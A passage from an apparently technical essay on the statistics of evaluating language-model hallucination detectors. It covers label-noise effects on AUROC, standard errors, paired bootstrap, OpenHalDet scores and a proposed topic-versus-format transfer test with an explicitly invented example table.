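Random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers labelled hallucinated that are really correct, and b the share of answers labelled correct that are really hallucinated. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

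measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

Suppose the true AUROC is 0.85 and the labeller misjudges 5% of hallucinated answers and 5% of correct ones. At a hallucination rate of 50%, a and b are both 0.05 and the measured AUROC is about 0.82. At a rate of 5%, 1,000 answers include 50 hallucinated ones, of which the labeller finds about 48. It also mislabels about 48 of the 950 correct answers, so half of the answers it labels as hallucinated are correct, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.67. Label errors can therefore make AUROC depend heavily on the hallucination rate, which has no effect when the labels are perfect.

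Errors that depend on the answer's form are worse, because they can favour a particular detector. A measure of word overlap tends to penalise long answers that include the right fact among other words. If it labels such answers as wrong, a detector that responds to length gets credit for agreeing with the mistake. According to Tong and colleagues, a 2025 study by Janiak and colleagues, *The Illusion of Progress*, found that labels based on wording and the effects of answer length can make detectors look better than they are. The spread of perplexity's scores in Yang and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment showed that labels can have a very large effect.

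The ARC-Challenge result in HalluScan may be partly a labelling problem too. A hallucination rate of 2.5% means very small models correctly answered 97.5% of a deliberately difficult set, which is hard to believe. If the labels came from searching each answer for a short reference, many wrong answers could have been marked correct.

Using one labeller for both datasets removes only part of the problem, because the same labeller may be accurate on trivia and poor on medicine. People should check a sample from each dataset, with extra answers from whichever class is rarer. Researchers can also score every detector with two kinds of label. If the detectors' ranking changes, the test hasn't established which one transfers best.

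### Sampling error

Many of the differences in this literature are small enough to be chance. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the usual formula for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. For an AUROC of A, measured on m hallucinated and n correct answers, it is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The quantity Q₁ estimates how often two random hallucinated answers both outrank the same correct one, and Q₂ how often one hallucinated answer outranks two correct ones.

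HaloScope's transfer test used a quarter of TruthfulQA, or about 204 questions. With an AUROC of 0.78 and 102 answers in each class, Q₁ is 0.639, Q₂ is 0.684 and the standard error is 0.032, which would give a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.84. If only 20 of the 204 answers were hallucinated, the standard error would nearly double, to 0.063.

HaloScope's score fell by 0.024 when its directions came from TriviaQA, which is less than the standard error of either score (about 0.032). But both versions judged the same questions, so an unusually easy sample would have raised both scores, and the difference is more certain than either score. The standard error of the difference is 0.032 × √(2 − 2r), where r is the correlation between the two estimates. It is 0.046 if r = 0 and 0.020 if r = 0.8. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.93 for a difference of 0.024 to be significant at the 5%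 level. Without a paired analysis, we can't tell whether the score fell slightly or not at all.

A paired bootstrap is a simple way to do that analysis. It draws questions from the test set at random, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set. It then calculates both detectors' AUROCs on that sample and records the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences give an interval. *Grounding Probes* used 10,000 repetitions on 2,700 answers to compare its probes with the same language models acting as judges. The probes' smallest lead was 0.166, with an interval from 0.146 to 0.186.

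The bootstrap does not correct for choosing the best of many results. *Grounding Probes* reports scoring about 944 configurations on the test set. It estimates the resulting bias by choosing the best of 84 of them on a random half of the data and scoring that choice on the other half, repeated 400 times. The best configuration's AUROC was too high by only 0.002 on average. The bias could be much larger in a test with 200 questions, where scores vary more by chance.

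The 30 transfer scores in a six-dataset transfer matrix are not independent. The five scores in a column use the same test questions, so an unusually easy sample raises all of them. The five in a row come from the same fitted detector, so an unlucky training run lowers all of them. If most of the variation comes from the test datasets, the mean is about as uncertain as an average of six independent scores, and a confidence interval that treats all 30 as independent will be too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

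When researchers test two detectors on the same matrix, they can subtract one detector's score from the other's in every cell and average the differences within each column. With six targets, this gives six average differences, which show more accurately how consistently one detector beats the other. They still don't show how that detector would do on a different kind of dataset if all six targets are general trivia.

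### A test that separates knowledge from format

A shared benchmark already takes care of several of these problems. Li and colleagues' benchmark, OpenHalDet, generates each answer once and stores it with five sampled alternatives, the token probabilities and the activations. Every detector then works from the same stored material and the same labels, and each training, validation and test split has the same hallucination rate. These are some of the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

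| Detector | Needs fitting | Question answering | Summaries | Code | Tool use | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.810 | 0.666 | 0.712 | 0.932 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.760 | 0.644 | 0.638 | 0.832 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore version | No | 0.729 | 0.615 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.738 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.625 | 0.521 | 0.666 | 0.602 | 0.648 |

SAPLMA was trained on labelled answers from each of these datasets, but an untrained method still beat it on the multilingual questions. The comparison also depends heavily on which untrained method is the baseline. Semantic entropy was the strongest untrained baseline in several transfer studies, but here it scored 0.135 lower than perplexity on question answering. On the same task with Qwen3-8B, perplexity scored 0.666, while asking the model to evaluate its own answer scored 0.769. If a paper compares its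 detector with only one untrained method, that method may therefore happen to be easy to beat.

OpenHalDet could support transfer tests with little extra compute, because refitting a probe on stored activations is quick. Its 17 datasets would give 272 source–target pairs. But subject and format change together in most of those pairs, so a larger transfer matrix alone wouldn't separate their effects.

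Testing the detector on trivia and biomedicine, each in free-answer and multiple-choice form, would separate the effects of topic and answer format. Each of the four test sets should contain about 500 hallucinated and 500 correct answers from the same language model, which would give a standard error of about 0.015 for an AUROC of 0.78. These fixed counts also give every set the same hallucination rate, but researchers should still report the natural rate, because that is what users will face.

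The new detector, SAPLMA and a plain linear probe would all train on free-answer trivia. Their layers, thresholds and other settings would also have to be chosen on that data, without using target labels. Perplexity, semantic entropy, self-evaluation and answer length would be applied directly to all four sets. A question-only probe would go through the same transfer as the trained detectors. If the new detector samples extra answers, a version without them should also be tested.

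The results might look like this invented example:

| Target | New detector, fitted on the target | New detector, transferred | SAPLMA, transferred | Best untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, free answer | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Biomedicine, free answer | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trivia, multiple choice | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Biomedicine, multiple choice | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

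Here, changing the subject lowers the new detector's score by 0.04, and changing the format lowers it by 0.10. Changing both lowers it by 0.13, close to the sum of 0.14, so the two effects hardly interact. The detector is still worth using on free-answer questions about biomedicine, where it beats SAPLMA by 0.04 and the best untrained method by 0.03. It isn't worth using on multiple-choice questions without refitting, even though its score of 0.70 on trivia is far above chance.

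With only two subjects, the design gives one estimate of the effect of changing subject, however many questions each set contains. It would need more subjects, such as law or geography, before anyone could generalise from it. Supplying a passage with each question would add a third format.
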